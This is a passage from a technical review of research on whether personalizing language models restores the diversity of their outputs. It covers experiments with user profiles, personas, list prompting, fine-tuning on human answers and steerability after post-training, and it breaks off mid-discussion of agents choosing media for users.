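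Kelley and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which personalization improves the shared memory, attention and reasoning of the person and the AI. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the paths through attention and reasoning were significant. But they measured reasoning by asking participants to rate the assistant after they had finished. People who were pleased with their campaign may have rated it higher, so the analysis can't show that better reasoning came first.

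### Did they become more varied?

On average, campaigns written with a personal profile were no more creative than those written with the generic assistant. They scored 1.4 points lower, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. A modest average gain or loss is therefore still possible, but the experiment rules out an average gain close to 20 points.

AI alone scored far below people working with any of the assistants. Adding a person to the generic assistant raised the average score by 21.9 points, and also adding a profile did not raise it further. All-AI work was also much less varied in the chains of stories that Li and colleagues studied. Some of the score increase from adding people may have come from mistakes, since a campaign is also unusual if its writer leaves out a required part or misreads the brief. Across the experiment, higher-quality campaigns tended to be less creative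 by this measure.

The claim that personalization counters homogenization therefore depends on results from the top third of campaigns by quality. In that group, creativity was 20.5 points higher with people's own profiles than with the generic assistant. But personalization also affected quality, so it changed which campaigns were in the top third.

This can produce a gain even if the ideas stay the same. Suppose ten people use the generic assistant. Five write conventional campaigns, which score 35 for creativity and 8 for quality, and five write unusual ones, which score 70 and 7. If a profile raised the quality of the unusual campaigns to 8 and changed nothing else, the average creativity of campaigns with a quality of 8 would rise from 35 to 52.5.

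The averages fit this reshuffling. If the top group contained a third of the campaigns in each arm, a gain of 20.5 points there and a loss of 1.4 overall would mean the remaining campaigns scored about 12 points lower with a personal profile. In the example, the lower group loses its unusual campaigns because they move into the top group. Kelley and colleagues found a similar gain of 17.6 points when they picked the top third by pairwise comparisons instead of scores, but that method also selects on quality.

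Better execution of unusual ideas would still be worth having. The paper reports that personalization led to a higher proportion of campaigns that were both good and creative, which would be a fairer comparison if it counted everyone in each arm, but gives no figures. Creativity tended to fall by 7.7 points for each extra point of quality. If profiles had only traded creativity for quality at that rate, creativity would have dropped by about 4 points instead of 1.4. Personalization may therefore have improved quality without the usual loss of originality, although a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

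### What the experiment didn't measure

Kelley and colleagues conclude that personalization enables "exploration of higher-entropy solution spaces and greater divergence in outcomes". Yet they report neither the entropy of the campaigns nor the average distance between pairs of campaigns in each arm. They also collected only one campaign per person, so they couldn't measure within-user variety or split total entropy into within-user and between-user parts.

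They came close to measuring between-user diversity in an analysis of the assistants' replies. For each of 239 participants, they averaged the embeddings of all the replies that person had received. They then compared the arms using the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × (mean distance between people in different arms) − (mean distance within the first arm) − (mean distance within the second arm)

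The last two terms measure how much the replies to different users differed, and the claim about divergence depends on them. The paper reports only the combined result, 0.060 for generic against personalized replies, which shows that the two sets differed but not which was more spread out.

The same analysis suggests that part of the change was common to all users. The average of the personalized replies was about half a standard deviation from the average of the generic ones. If each profile had shifted the replies in a different direction, those shifts would largely have cancelled out in the average. A shared shift is consistent with the assistant's tendency to write more and ask fewer questions, which would move replies away from the generic average without making them differ more between users.

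The profiles may also have been less individual than they seem. A language model classified 34 percent of the personalized assistant's replies as tailored to the user, compared with 7.6 percent of the generic assistant's. Nearly four fifths of the tailored replies drew on conscientiousness and about two thirds on openness to experience. An assistant that suggests a structured plan to many conscientious people has adapted to all of them in the same way.

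### The stranger's profile

An assistant with a stranger's profile improved quality almost as much as one with the participant's own. It also had the highest average creativity. The 5-point difference between the two gains in the top third could be due to chance. The assistants' replies in the two groups overlapped so much that the analysis found no significant difference between them (*p* = 0.49). About 90 percent of participants in each group felt the system suited their needs or preferences, compared with 72 percent of those with the generic assistant.

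These results count against the idea that the benefit comes from the AI understanding its partner. They fit better with the idea that it comes from the AI having a different prior for each person, because the strangers' profiles also varied from user to user. If so, it matters more that the context differs between users than that it describes each one accurately. For example, an assistant that wrongly believed Ana was a night nurse and Ben a beekeeper could still give them different metaphors.

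There are three reasons for caution. First, the strangers' profiles were quite similar to the participants' own, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Many participants had related jobs, and all had taken the same tests, so a stranger's profile could often have fitted fairly well. Second, despite random assignment, about 43 percent of the group with strangers' profiles had a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 23 percent of the generic group, and this extra education may have helped their campaigns. Third, in the scores from the three larger AI judges, strangers' profiles produced a smaller gain than people's own (0.26 against 0.36 points), and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

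A fourth arm in which every assistant had the same profile would have been useful. If its campaigns were as good and as unusual as the others, the benefit would come from having any profile at all, perhaps because the longer prompt makes the assistant deliver more. The campaigns could then all shift away from the old average in the same direction and remain similar to one another. If the campaigns differed from one another only when the profiles did, the case for individual-specific priors would be much stronger.

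*Less Is Personal* (2026), a study of how short a useful profile can be, reports another swap. Replacing a user's profile with one from another user with similar content barely changed an index of output quality, which went from 100.0 to 99.1. But the profile's benefit for predicting the reference text fell by about 40 percent, from 0.041 to 0.024 per token. So a profile's fit to the user may matter little for producing good text and considerably more for producing the text that user would have written.

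### Imitating a person's style through the prompt

Personalization might do more for style than for ideas, since a few samples of someone's writing directly show how that person writes. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) tested this with posts by 50 bloggers from around the early 2000s. A Qwen model wrote new posts from neutral summaries of real ones. It received either no information about the blogger or one of three things: five sample posts, a written description of the blogger's style, or samples alongside contrasting posts by other people.

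Sawant compared the results using LUAR, a model trained to recognize whether two texts have the same author. The table gives the average similarity between small batches of posts.

| Posts compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Generated for the same blogger | 0.932 |
| Generated for different bloggers | 0.858 |
| Really written by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Really written by different bloggers | 0.626 |
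| One generated, one real | 0.522 |

In about 92 percent of comparisons, two batches of posts generated for the same blogger were more alike than two batches generated for different bloggers. But posts generated for different people were more alike than real posts by a single person. In cosine distance, the generated posts for different bloggers were only about 38 percent as far apart as the real ones.

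Even that difference may not come entirely from personalization, because the summaries came from each blogger's own posts, so two batches for the same blogger also shared subjects. Sawant doesn't give separate averages for posts written with and without information about the blogger, so it's unclear how much diversity the information added. The personalized versions scored between 0.494 and 0.508 in similarity to the real blogger's posts, barely above the 0.484 for posts written with no information. LUAR was also trained on Reddit posts written by people, so its scores for AI text may be less reliable.

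One of Sawant's examples shows how a model can pick up the surface of a style. A blogger looked back on the previous year in a post titled "Journey Inside My Mind", which listed links to old posts. Given a description of that blogger's style, the model began with "Cheers!!!" and then reflected in general terms on how much can change in a short time. The exclamation marks fit the blogger's style, but the content could have appeared on almost anyone's blog.

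A writing sample can also reveal more about its genre than its author. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes an assistant that adapted to one sample from each participant. Someone who supplied a creative story got suggestions full of metaphors, while someone who supplied a grant proposal got suggestions about algorithms and improvements. Without a sample, the assistant tended to repeat the task instructions and use stock words such as "leverage". The samples made the suggestions less generic, but the person who supplied the story might have wanted plain prose for a business letter.

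### Tools for everyday writing

Studies of personalized writing tools usually measure whether the tools help users, which doesn't show whether those users' texts become more alike. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for writing delicate emails, such as withdrawing from a conference or asking for a raise. The tool prompts users to consider factors such as their relationship with the recipient, splits the draft into parts they can adjust separately, and saves successful choices for later emails.

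In Yao and colleagues' test with 16 people, users rated drafts from the tool 5.81 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for a standard chatbot interface. Saved choices cut the time needed to set up later emails by 58.5 percent. This reduces the effort of interacting with the AI, which Castro and colleagues' model predicts will increase variety between users. Yao and colleagues don't report testing that prediction.

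Their preliminary interviews suggest how the tool might affect both kinds of diversity. One person complained that language models always open emails with "I hope this message finds you well", and said they always replaced it with their own greeting. If the tool remembers everyone's preferred greeting, different people's emails will start differently, but each person's emails may start more uniformly. People probably want that uniformity in a greeting, but they might not want it in an argument or an apology.

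Other recent studies leave the same gap. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), personalization improved only one of nine ratings of participants' writing, the one for precision of wording, and according to the study's title, it undermined their autonomy and sense of ownership. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to rewrite AI-edited text in a user's style, but it used documents from only one person, so it could not compare results between people.

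### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Training changes a model's probabilities directly, so it might remove habits that prompting cannot. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared training with prompting on literary style. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate award-winning authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the new excerpt's content.

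For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the copy to reproduce each excerpt from its description. They excluded from training the passages they would later ask it to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

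| Share of choices that favoured the AI | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

(The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned AI directly. Those for prompted AI follow from its odds ratios, assuming the same relationship between odds ratios and percentages.)

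Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to identify as AI-generated. The detection program Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Clichés partly explained the link between detection and the trained writers' dislike of prompted text, but that link largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Detectors rely on features that AI texts share, so the drop in detection suggests that the thirty models had lost at least some of their common style.

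Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't set out to measure diversity, however, and their main comparison used only one fine-tuned excerpt per author, so it can't show whether ten excerpts from the Rushdie model would differ as much as ten by Rushdie. The models also didn't have to invent a scene, because the content came from a passage the author had already written. The study gives strong evidence that training can capture an individual style, but it doesn't show whether training widens the range of ideas.

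Ordinary users may also lack the writing this method needs. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81, and the method worked about as well for authors with a small body of work as for those with a large one. But even the small bodies of work consisted of published books. Most people have written far less, and all of it may be emails.

### Training on many authors at once

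When each person provides less text, developers may want to combine what they learn from many users. In *FAVoR*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the differences between users. They used posts by 50 bloggers and trained a small Qwen model to continue posts it hadn't seen. The training was federated, meaning each author's text stayed on their own device and only changes to the model's weights went to a central server. These changes were confined to an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise fixed model.

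In the simplest version, the server averages everyone's changes into one shared adapter. The researchers' alternative keeps a second adapter on each author's device. This adapter stores corrections specific to that author and is never averaged with the others. The researchers measured how often a style classifier trained on 50 other bloggers matched a continuation to the right author.

The classifier identified the right blogger 20 percent of the time with one averaged adapter and 40 percent when private corrections were added. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. On stories from 50 Reddit writers, accuracy rose from 13 to 56 percent. The methods scored almost the same on standard measures of how well the continuations matched the originals in meaning, so a developer who checked only those could miss the loss of individual style.

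The method also trained the private adapters to match each author's style as the classifier represented it, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But without that step accuracy was still 38 percent, which preserved most of the gain. Three independent measures also favoured the private adapters over pooled training, though by less. On one of them, the chance that a continuation was closer to its own author's writing than to another author's on the same topic rose from about 74 percent with pooled training to about 77 percent. Models trained separately on each author did nearly as well, so the separation was the main reason the differences survived. This agrees with Thejaswi and colleagues' prediction that an assistant will make its users' styles more alike if it learns partly from everyone.

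This is the most direct evidence here that the way developers personalize a model affects between-user diversity. The evidence is limited to style, because each continuation started from the first 96 tokens of a real post, which had already set the subject. Posts that are easy to attribute to a user also aren't necessarily varied, since a model could make someone's posts recognizable by ending them all with the same joke.

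Han and colleagues also tested how much writing a new user must provide. They trained the shared adapter on 40 authors, then trained a private adapter for each of 10 new authors on only eight samples. The classifier picked the right author 64 percent of the time when the private adapter started from the shared one, compared with 43 percent when it started from the original model and 15 percent with the shared adapter alone. With 16 or more samples, starting from the shared adapter no longer reliably helped. Learning from other people can therefore help a model capture an individual's style when it has very little of that person's writing, provided that the final adjustments come only from that person's samples.

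## Can invented personas, prompts or retraining restore diversity?

Personalization requires information about each user, which takes effort to collect. Other methods try to make outputs more varied without that information, by giving the model invented personas, asking it for more than one answer, or changing its training. If they restore as much diversity as personalization does, user profiles are worth collecting only for any other benefits they provide.

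### Ten storytellers instead of one

Doshi and Hauser's writers all received story ideas generated from the same one-line instruction, which probably made their stories more alike. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, repeated the experiment with more varied ideas. They had a model list 14 ways people differ, such as cultural background, thinking style and hobbies, and combine these traits at random into ten personas. GPT-4o then wrote 30 adventure plots as each persona.

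Two plots by different personas had an average embedding similarity of 0.829, compared with 0.874 for two plots by the same persona and 0.910 for two plots from a generic prompt. So each persona's plots were still fairly similar to one another, though a little less so than the generic prompt's. The most distinctive persona liked comedy and wrote about floating hotels and aliens who communicate through balloon animals. The least distinctive was Elena, an entrepreneurial North American.

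An early version of the paper reported a much larger contrast, with a similarity of 0.92 within personas and only 0.20 between them. The 0.20 supposedly compared the average plots of different personas, but averages should be more alike than single plots. Given the later figures, the similarity between those averages would have to be above 0.9.

Wan and Kalman then had people write short stories alone, with one optional plot from the pool, or with up to five. They scored how similar each of 97 stories was to its group's average, as Doshi and Hauser had done.

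| Change in similarity compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser (generic ideas) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| Wan and Kalman (ideas from personas) | −0.49 points | −0.36 points |

Neither decrease is statistically significant, and with a standard error of 0.5 points, a small increase remains possible. The results differ more clearly from those of the earlier experiment, by 1.36 points with one idea (about two and a half standard errors), though with five ideas the difference falls just short of significance. In a separate analysis of pairs of stories, those written with one idea were significantly more diverse than those written alone (*p* = 0.019), but the difference was not significant in a more cautious version of that analysis (*p* = 0.064).

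The experiment had no group that received generic ideas, so a newer model or different participants could also explain why the stories didn't converge. Nobody rated the stories for creativity, so it's unclear whether the personas' ideas improved them as much as the generic ideas had. The journal version, *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026), accordingly claims that varied ideas can preserve diversity and reports only some evidence that they increase it.

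### Choosing personas that are far apart

Personas built from random traits may lead to similar answers. *Breaking Homogeneity* therefore embeds a large pool of persona descriptions and compares two rules for picking five of them. The coverage rule picks five that are close to as much of the pool as possible. The dispersion rule picks the five whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. If most of the pool were office workers, the coverage rule would pick mainly different kinds of office worker, while the dispersion rule might pick a shepherd and an astronaut.

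An evolutionary method then adds personas that the pool lacks. In each round, a language model rewrites the most isolated personas, using written feedback on how isolated they are. The method keeps the new versions that are valid and isolated enough, removes near-duplicates, and repeats. The dispersion rule then picks five from the enlarged pool. The distance between the closest two was 24.4 for the evolved personas, compared with 13.7 for five random ones.

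These evolved personas differ greatly from one another but represent almost nobody in the original pool. The researchers chose a radius at which the best five personas would cover 90 percent of that pool. At that radius, five random personas covered 59 percent, and the five evolved ones covered 0.2 percent.

In the main test, a Gemma model listed 25 uses for each everyday object. The table also includes a prompt other researchers designed to make answers more creative.

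| | Diversity score | Originality score | Categories of use, out of about 25 uses | Valid uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 10.8 | 7 | 98.4% |
| Five random personas | 1.54 | 11.9 | 8 | 99.3% |
| Five evolved personas | 2.53 | 13.6 | 11 | 98.5% |
| Creativity prompt, no personas | about 5.2 | 17.2 | 12 | 96.8% |
| Creativity prompt and evolved personas | 6.11 | 17.7 | 14 | 97.9% |

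(The counts of categories are approximate, calculated from the paper's average number of categories per valid use.)

Compared with the task alone, evolved personas raised diversity by 78.8 percent and originality by 26.1 percent, while random personas raised them by 8.7 and 10.2 percent. The diversity score measures how far the answers extend in embedding space, so a few extreme answers can raise it a lot. The number of categories is easier to interpret, and it rose from about seven to eleven. The creativity prompt scored higher than personas on all three measures, and combining the two scored highest. But usefulness fell by 5 percent with evolved personas alone and by 21 percent with the combination.

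The scoring was largely automated. The study measured diversity and originality with embeddings and used a Qwen model as the judge. The results therefore show that the answers changed considerably, but not that people would find them more creative.

Random personas did much better on the open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. They lowered the average similarity between answers from 0.946 to 0.864, and evolved personas lowered it to 0.798. More than half of the improvement therefore came from using different personas, even with no effort to make them far apart. Across 14 sets of personas, those that were farther apart tended to produce answers that were farther apart, but the correlation was only 0.55 on these requests and 0.40 on the uses task, where it could be due to chance.

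Giving the model a persona didn't make its repeated answers more alike. If each evolved persona wrote ten of the fifty answers to a request, the paper's averages imply a mean distance of about 0.10 between answers from the same persona, compared with 0.05 with no persona. Developers could have the software pick a new persona for every request, which would give each user more variety, but the answers wouldn't depend on who the user is. They could instead permanently assign each user a different persona, but then much of the variety would be between users rather than among the answers each user sees.

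### Asking for several answers at once

An even simpler method is to ask for more than one answer. Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the model writes down several answers and a probability for each. It works in three steps:

1. The user adds an instruction to the request. VentureBeat gives a short version: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution."
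2. The model writes a list. For a metaphor about time, it might offer a river (0.35), a thief (0.25), a healer (0.20), a sculptor (0.10) and a weaver (0.10).
3. The user reads the whole list, or a program draws one answer according to the probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

If everyone received this list and a program drew one metaphor for each person, two people's metaphors would match about 25 percent of the time. If the model instead gave each person a single answer and chose the river 80 percent of the time, they would match at least 64 percent of the time. The method can work even when a model nearly always gives its most typical response, because the typical response to a request for five metaphors contains five different ones. The model writes the probabilities as text, and they needn't match how often it would actually give each answer. In a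 stricter prompt, Zhang and colleagues ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10, to keep the most obvious ones off the list.

Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling, which asks a model to write several answers and give their probabilities, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as asking directly. They present it as a way around typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of asking for several answers from the effect of asking for probabilities.

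Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested the effect of asking for probabilities by comparing verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every answer the model could think of. They scored sets of answers by diversity coverage, the total quality of the different answers divided by the highest total possible for a set of that size. On open-ended prompts with fifty answers, asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's score by 21 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's by 8 percent. When they put the instructions in the system prompt, as in the original method, asking for probabilities made almost no difference. Results were mixed on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week.

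The probabilities therefore seem to add little, and most of the benefit probably comes from asking for a list. However, the comparison covered only two models and didn't include the stricter prompt for unlikely responses.

Asking for answers in a list lowers their quality. Liu and colleagues collected fifty answers to each of a set of real user requests, either one at a time or in lists. For an average model, lists raised the number of different answers from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. On another set of prompts, answers in lists were also about two thirds shorter, and those later in each list scored lower. A reward model scored the quality, so some of the apparent decline may reflect its bias toward longer or more familiar answers.

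Users who ask for a list wouldn't all get the same one. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 7.4 answers per list, so fifty answers took about seven lists. Those fifty included 27 different answers, compared with about seven if the lists had been identical and fifty if they hadn't overlapped at all.

Prompts also can't recover everything that training removed. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that asking for several stories at once made post-trained Llama and Qwen models more diverse, but still much less diverse than their base models.

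### Picking the right model for each request

Liu and colleagues also tried using different models for different requests. They tested 18 open-weight models and found that none was the most diverse on every prompt. The most diverse overall was the tiny OLMo 2 1B, which gave 42.6 different answers out of fifty, but their average quality was only 3.0.

OLMo's diversity coverage was 23.8 percent. Always choosing the best model for each request would have raised this to 33.0 percent, but finding that model means running all of them. So the team trained a router, a small classifier that predicts which model will do best. It reached 26.3 percent but took two to three times as long as using OLMo alone, mainly because it often chose larger models. On a different set of prompts, its advantage was too small to rule out chance.

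The gain is modest, and combining answers from more than two models didn't increase it. This fits the earlier finding that different models tend to produce similar ideas.

### Fine-tuning on what people actually answer

Supervised fine-tuning removed more variety from Olmo 3 than any other training stage, but this may be due to the narrow examples rather than fine-tuning itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning on varied human answers could restore variety.

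They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. A ratio below 1 means the model is too diverse, which they call over-dispersion.

Fine-tuning can miss the human level in either direction. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who give answer *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the model's average error in that share over many training runs, then

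model's expected match rate = Σ*p*ᵢ² + variance + Σ*b*ᵢ² + 2Σ*p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

The first term is the human match rate, which is how often two people give the same answer. If 60 percent of people answer A and 40 percent answer B, for example, two people match 52 percent of the time. The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from one training run to the next. The variance and the squared errors can only make the model less diverse, while the last term can make it more or less diverse.

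| Model's probabilities for A and B | Variance | Σ*b*ᵢ² | 2Σ*p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ | Expected match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 80/20 in half of runs, 40/60 in the others | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The last model is correct on average across training runs, but each run still tends to produce less varied output than people do. This can happen when developers have too few examples, because each run then depends heavily on which examples they happened to collect.

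Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two match rates is at most √KL(*p*‖*q*), where *q* stands for the model's probabilities. A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the gap to 0.1. Since supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence when it succeeds, enough human examples should bring the model's diversity to the human level. But a model can match human diversity without matching human preferences. If people answered A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, a model with those percentages swapped would have the same match rate but the wrong preferences.

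They tested this with four small Gemma and Qwen models on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the survey's answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 real responses, all four models came within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model started close to it, but early in fine-tuning its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey.

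Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' solutions to programming problems were more diverse than human solutions, and the two Gemma models' were less diverse. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four models closer to the human level. However, the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python. Some of the excess diversity may therefore have been mistakes, and removing those wouldn't harm users.

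The survey results are strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow the range of a model's output. But choosing from a short list of answers is much easier than writing a story, and the study didn't test whether the models remained good assistants. To fine-tune models this way for creative requests, developers would need many good human responses to similar requests.

### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

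Springer and colleagues try to avoid the need for varied fine-tuning examples by separating what a response is about from how the model writes it. If *z* is a short description of the content, the probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*z*|*x*) × P(*y*|*x*, *z*), summed over all descriptions *z*

Ordinary fine-tuning changes both parts. Springer and colleagues want to keep the first part as it was after pretraining, which covers a huge range of subjects, and change only the second.

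In pretraining, tags before each passage describe its topic, setting, characters and so on. Another language model writes these tags. In fine-tuning, each example response also has tags, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a response that fits its tags without learning to prefer the tags in the examples. The finished model writes its own tags first and then a matching response. The software can hide the tags from the user.

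For a story beginning "Once upon a time", the ordinary model wrote about a girl called Alice in a tiny cottage. The new model first chose tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein. It then wrote a story that was a bit confused, since it introduced a woman called Amira but went on to give the characters' names as Mir Hussein and Abbey.

| Diversity of stories | 0.6 billion weights | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
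|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

The scores are entropies, averaged over features such as genre and location that a language model identified in each story. The largest tagged model nearly matched the ordinary one on reasoning and knowledge tests (62.3 against 62.4 percent) and did slightly better on grade-school mathematics (36.4 against 35.4 percent). Its stories were also more diverse than the ordinary model's at the same level of judged quality.

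Most of the benefit disappeared when the model didn't write tags before its response, or when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning. Developers therefore have to tag the pretraining text and train a new model rather than add the method to an existing one. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, so it's unclear how well the method works in a large assistant trained with preference optimization.

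Other recent work trains models to vary their answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special tokens to the prompt that direct the model towards different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) uses a similar control and reports that it preserves a wider range of solutions during reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. Such a control resembles a persona without a description. Developers could also change the training objective, as the split KL penalty does.

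### Variety that doesn't know the user

The results below come from different tests, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Diversity gained | Quality lost | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten invented personas | People's stories no more alike than without AI | Not measured | Writing the personas once |
| Five evolved personas | From about 7 to 11 categories of use | 5% of usefulness | A search for personas, which can serve many tasks |
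| Asking for a list | From 13.7 to 27.8 different answers out of 50 | 1.2 points out of 10 | More text to generate and read |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Within 10% of human variety on surveys | Not measured | Thousands of responses from the right population |
| Training with tags | Up to 85% of the loss avoided | Almost none on standard tests | Pretraining a new model |

For someone who wants a few more ideas, asking for a list or using a creativity prompt is the obvious first choice, since it's free and works immediately. Developers who can train their own models have better options, because the training methods don't require users to change their prompts.

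Most of these methods cannot match answers to individual users. Suppose 60 percent of users want answer A and 40 percent want B. An assistant that always gives A suits 60 percent of them. An assistant that gives A to a random 60 percent of users and B to the rest has more diverse answers, but it suits only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent. An assistant that had each user's preference could produce the same overall mix and suit everyone.

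Lists partly avoid this problem, because users can choose for themselves if the list contains both A and B. That works well for slogans or gift ideas, but few people want to read five versions of a long report. A profile that included the relevant preference could spare them the extra reading. Having the user's own profile may matter less when many different answers would serve them equally well. In Kelley and colleagues' marketing experiment, a stranger's profile improved campaigns almost as much as the participant's own.

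## When does personalization fail to help, or narrow outputs further?

A profile can change a model's answers only if the model acts on it. Post-training narrows what a model writes by default, and it may also make the model harder to steer, which would make personalization less effective.

### Training that makes a model harder to steer

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this by training models to take one side. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension. In one of them, a traveller can either schedule everything in advance or decide along the way, and the choice reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model to favour one end and another copy to favour the other, then tested the copies on questions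 left out of the training.

Each model answered every question without a specified perspective, which gave its default answer. In the steerability test, the model was told to answer from one side. In the recognition test, it was given a description of one side and asked which answer matched it. A model passed either test on a question only if it succeeded for both sides.

| Llama 3.1, average of twelve copies | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
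|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the favoured answer by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Takes either side on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

(The 50 percent comes from averaging over copies trained in opposite directions.)

For the last column, Dierking and colleagues trained the one-sided models further on recognition questions alone, with no examples of taking a side on request. The models became steerable again, and most copies kept their new default. This suggests that the one-sided models had been hard to steer mostly because they could no longer match answers to sides, not because they refused to give them. However, the recognition and steering prompts used similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

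A second dataset also suggests a weaker link between recognition and steerability. Its political survey questions are ones on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Failed recognition therefore can't explain the whole loss, although recognition training still raised steerability to 66 percent.

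The fall to 0.9 percent almost certainly exaggerates the problem in deployed assistants. Developers train those assistants towards many goals, including following instructions, while the copies in this experiment saw only examples that favoured one side. GPT-4.1 mini was highly steerable when the experiment began, even though it had already had OpenAI's ordinary post-training. Dierking and colleagues say they didn't design the setup to characterize deployed models.

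The loss was also milder when Llama wrote answers in its own words. Its compliance with instructions to take the side it had been trained against fell from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 7 means full compliance and 4 means neutral. Some copies that always picked the favoured option in multiple-choice questions could still argue for the other one.

When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, steerability stayed above 80 percent under a strong KL penalty (a coefficient of 2) but fell below 25 percent under a weak one (0.05), and developers often use penalties that weak. When they trained Llama with reinforcement learning at the weakest penalty, preference data split 75/25 shifted the model's default as much as unanimous data did. A 55/45 split had a smaller effect.

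Recognition training leaves the model's default outputs narrow, so Dierking and colleagues propose a separate method to broaden them. The developer chooses a target share *q* for each perspective, and training penalizes departures from it. If ordinary training would give a perspective the share *p*, its new share is proportional to *p*^(1 − α) × *q*^α, where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). For example, if ordinary training would give two perspectives shares of 98 and 2 percent and the targets are 60 and 40, setting α to 0.5 produces shares of about 90 and 10. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of perspectives closer to its target, but it is not yet known whether the method preserves steerability.

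### Agents that choose for people

When a model does respond to a profile, it may give each user a distinctive answer and keep repeating it, like the assistant that always gave one user A and the other B. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, looked for this pattern in AI agents that make choices for people.

The first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the person already followed. It did this both as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personalized agent, with the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

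Both agents favoured popular pages, the generic one by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalized one by 0.08. But the personalized agent reduced the spread of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic one. These effects are small, perhaps because the agents could only choose among things the person already liked.

The second study is a better test because 348 people made fresh choices. Each person picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for them. One personalized agent received a summary of the person's past messages to ChatGPT. Another received the person's own picks from the same list and had to add to them. The table gives the difference from people's own choices in standard deviations, calculated from the study's estimates.

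| Agent | Unpopularity of items | Spread over categories | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, whole list at once | −1.42 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| Chat summary, whole list at once | +0.48 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
| Past picks, whole list at once | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Generic, one item at a time | −1.57 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| Chat summary, one item at a time | +0.37 | −0.13 | −0.38 |
| Past picks, one item at a time | +0.32 | −1.36 | −0.93 |

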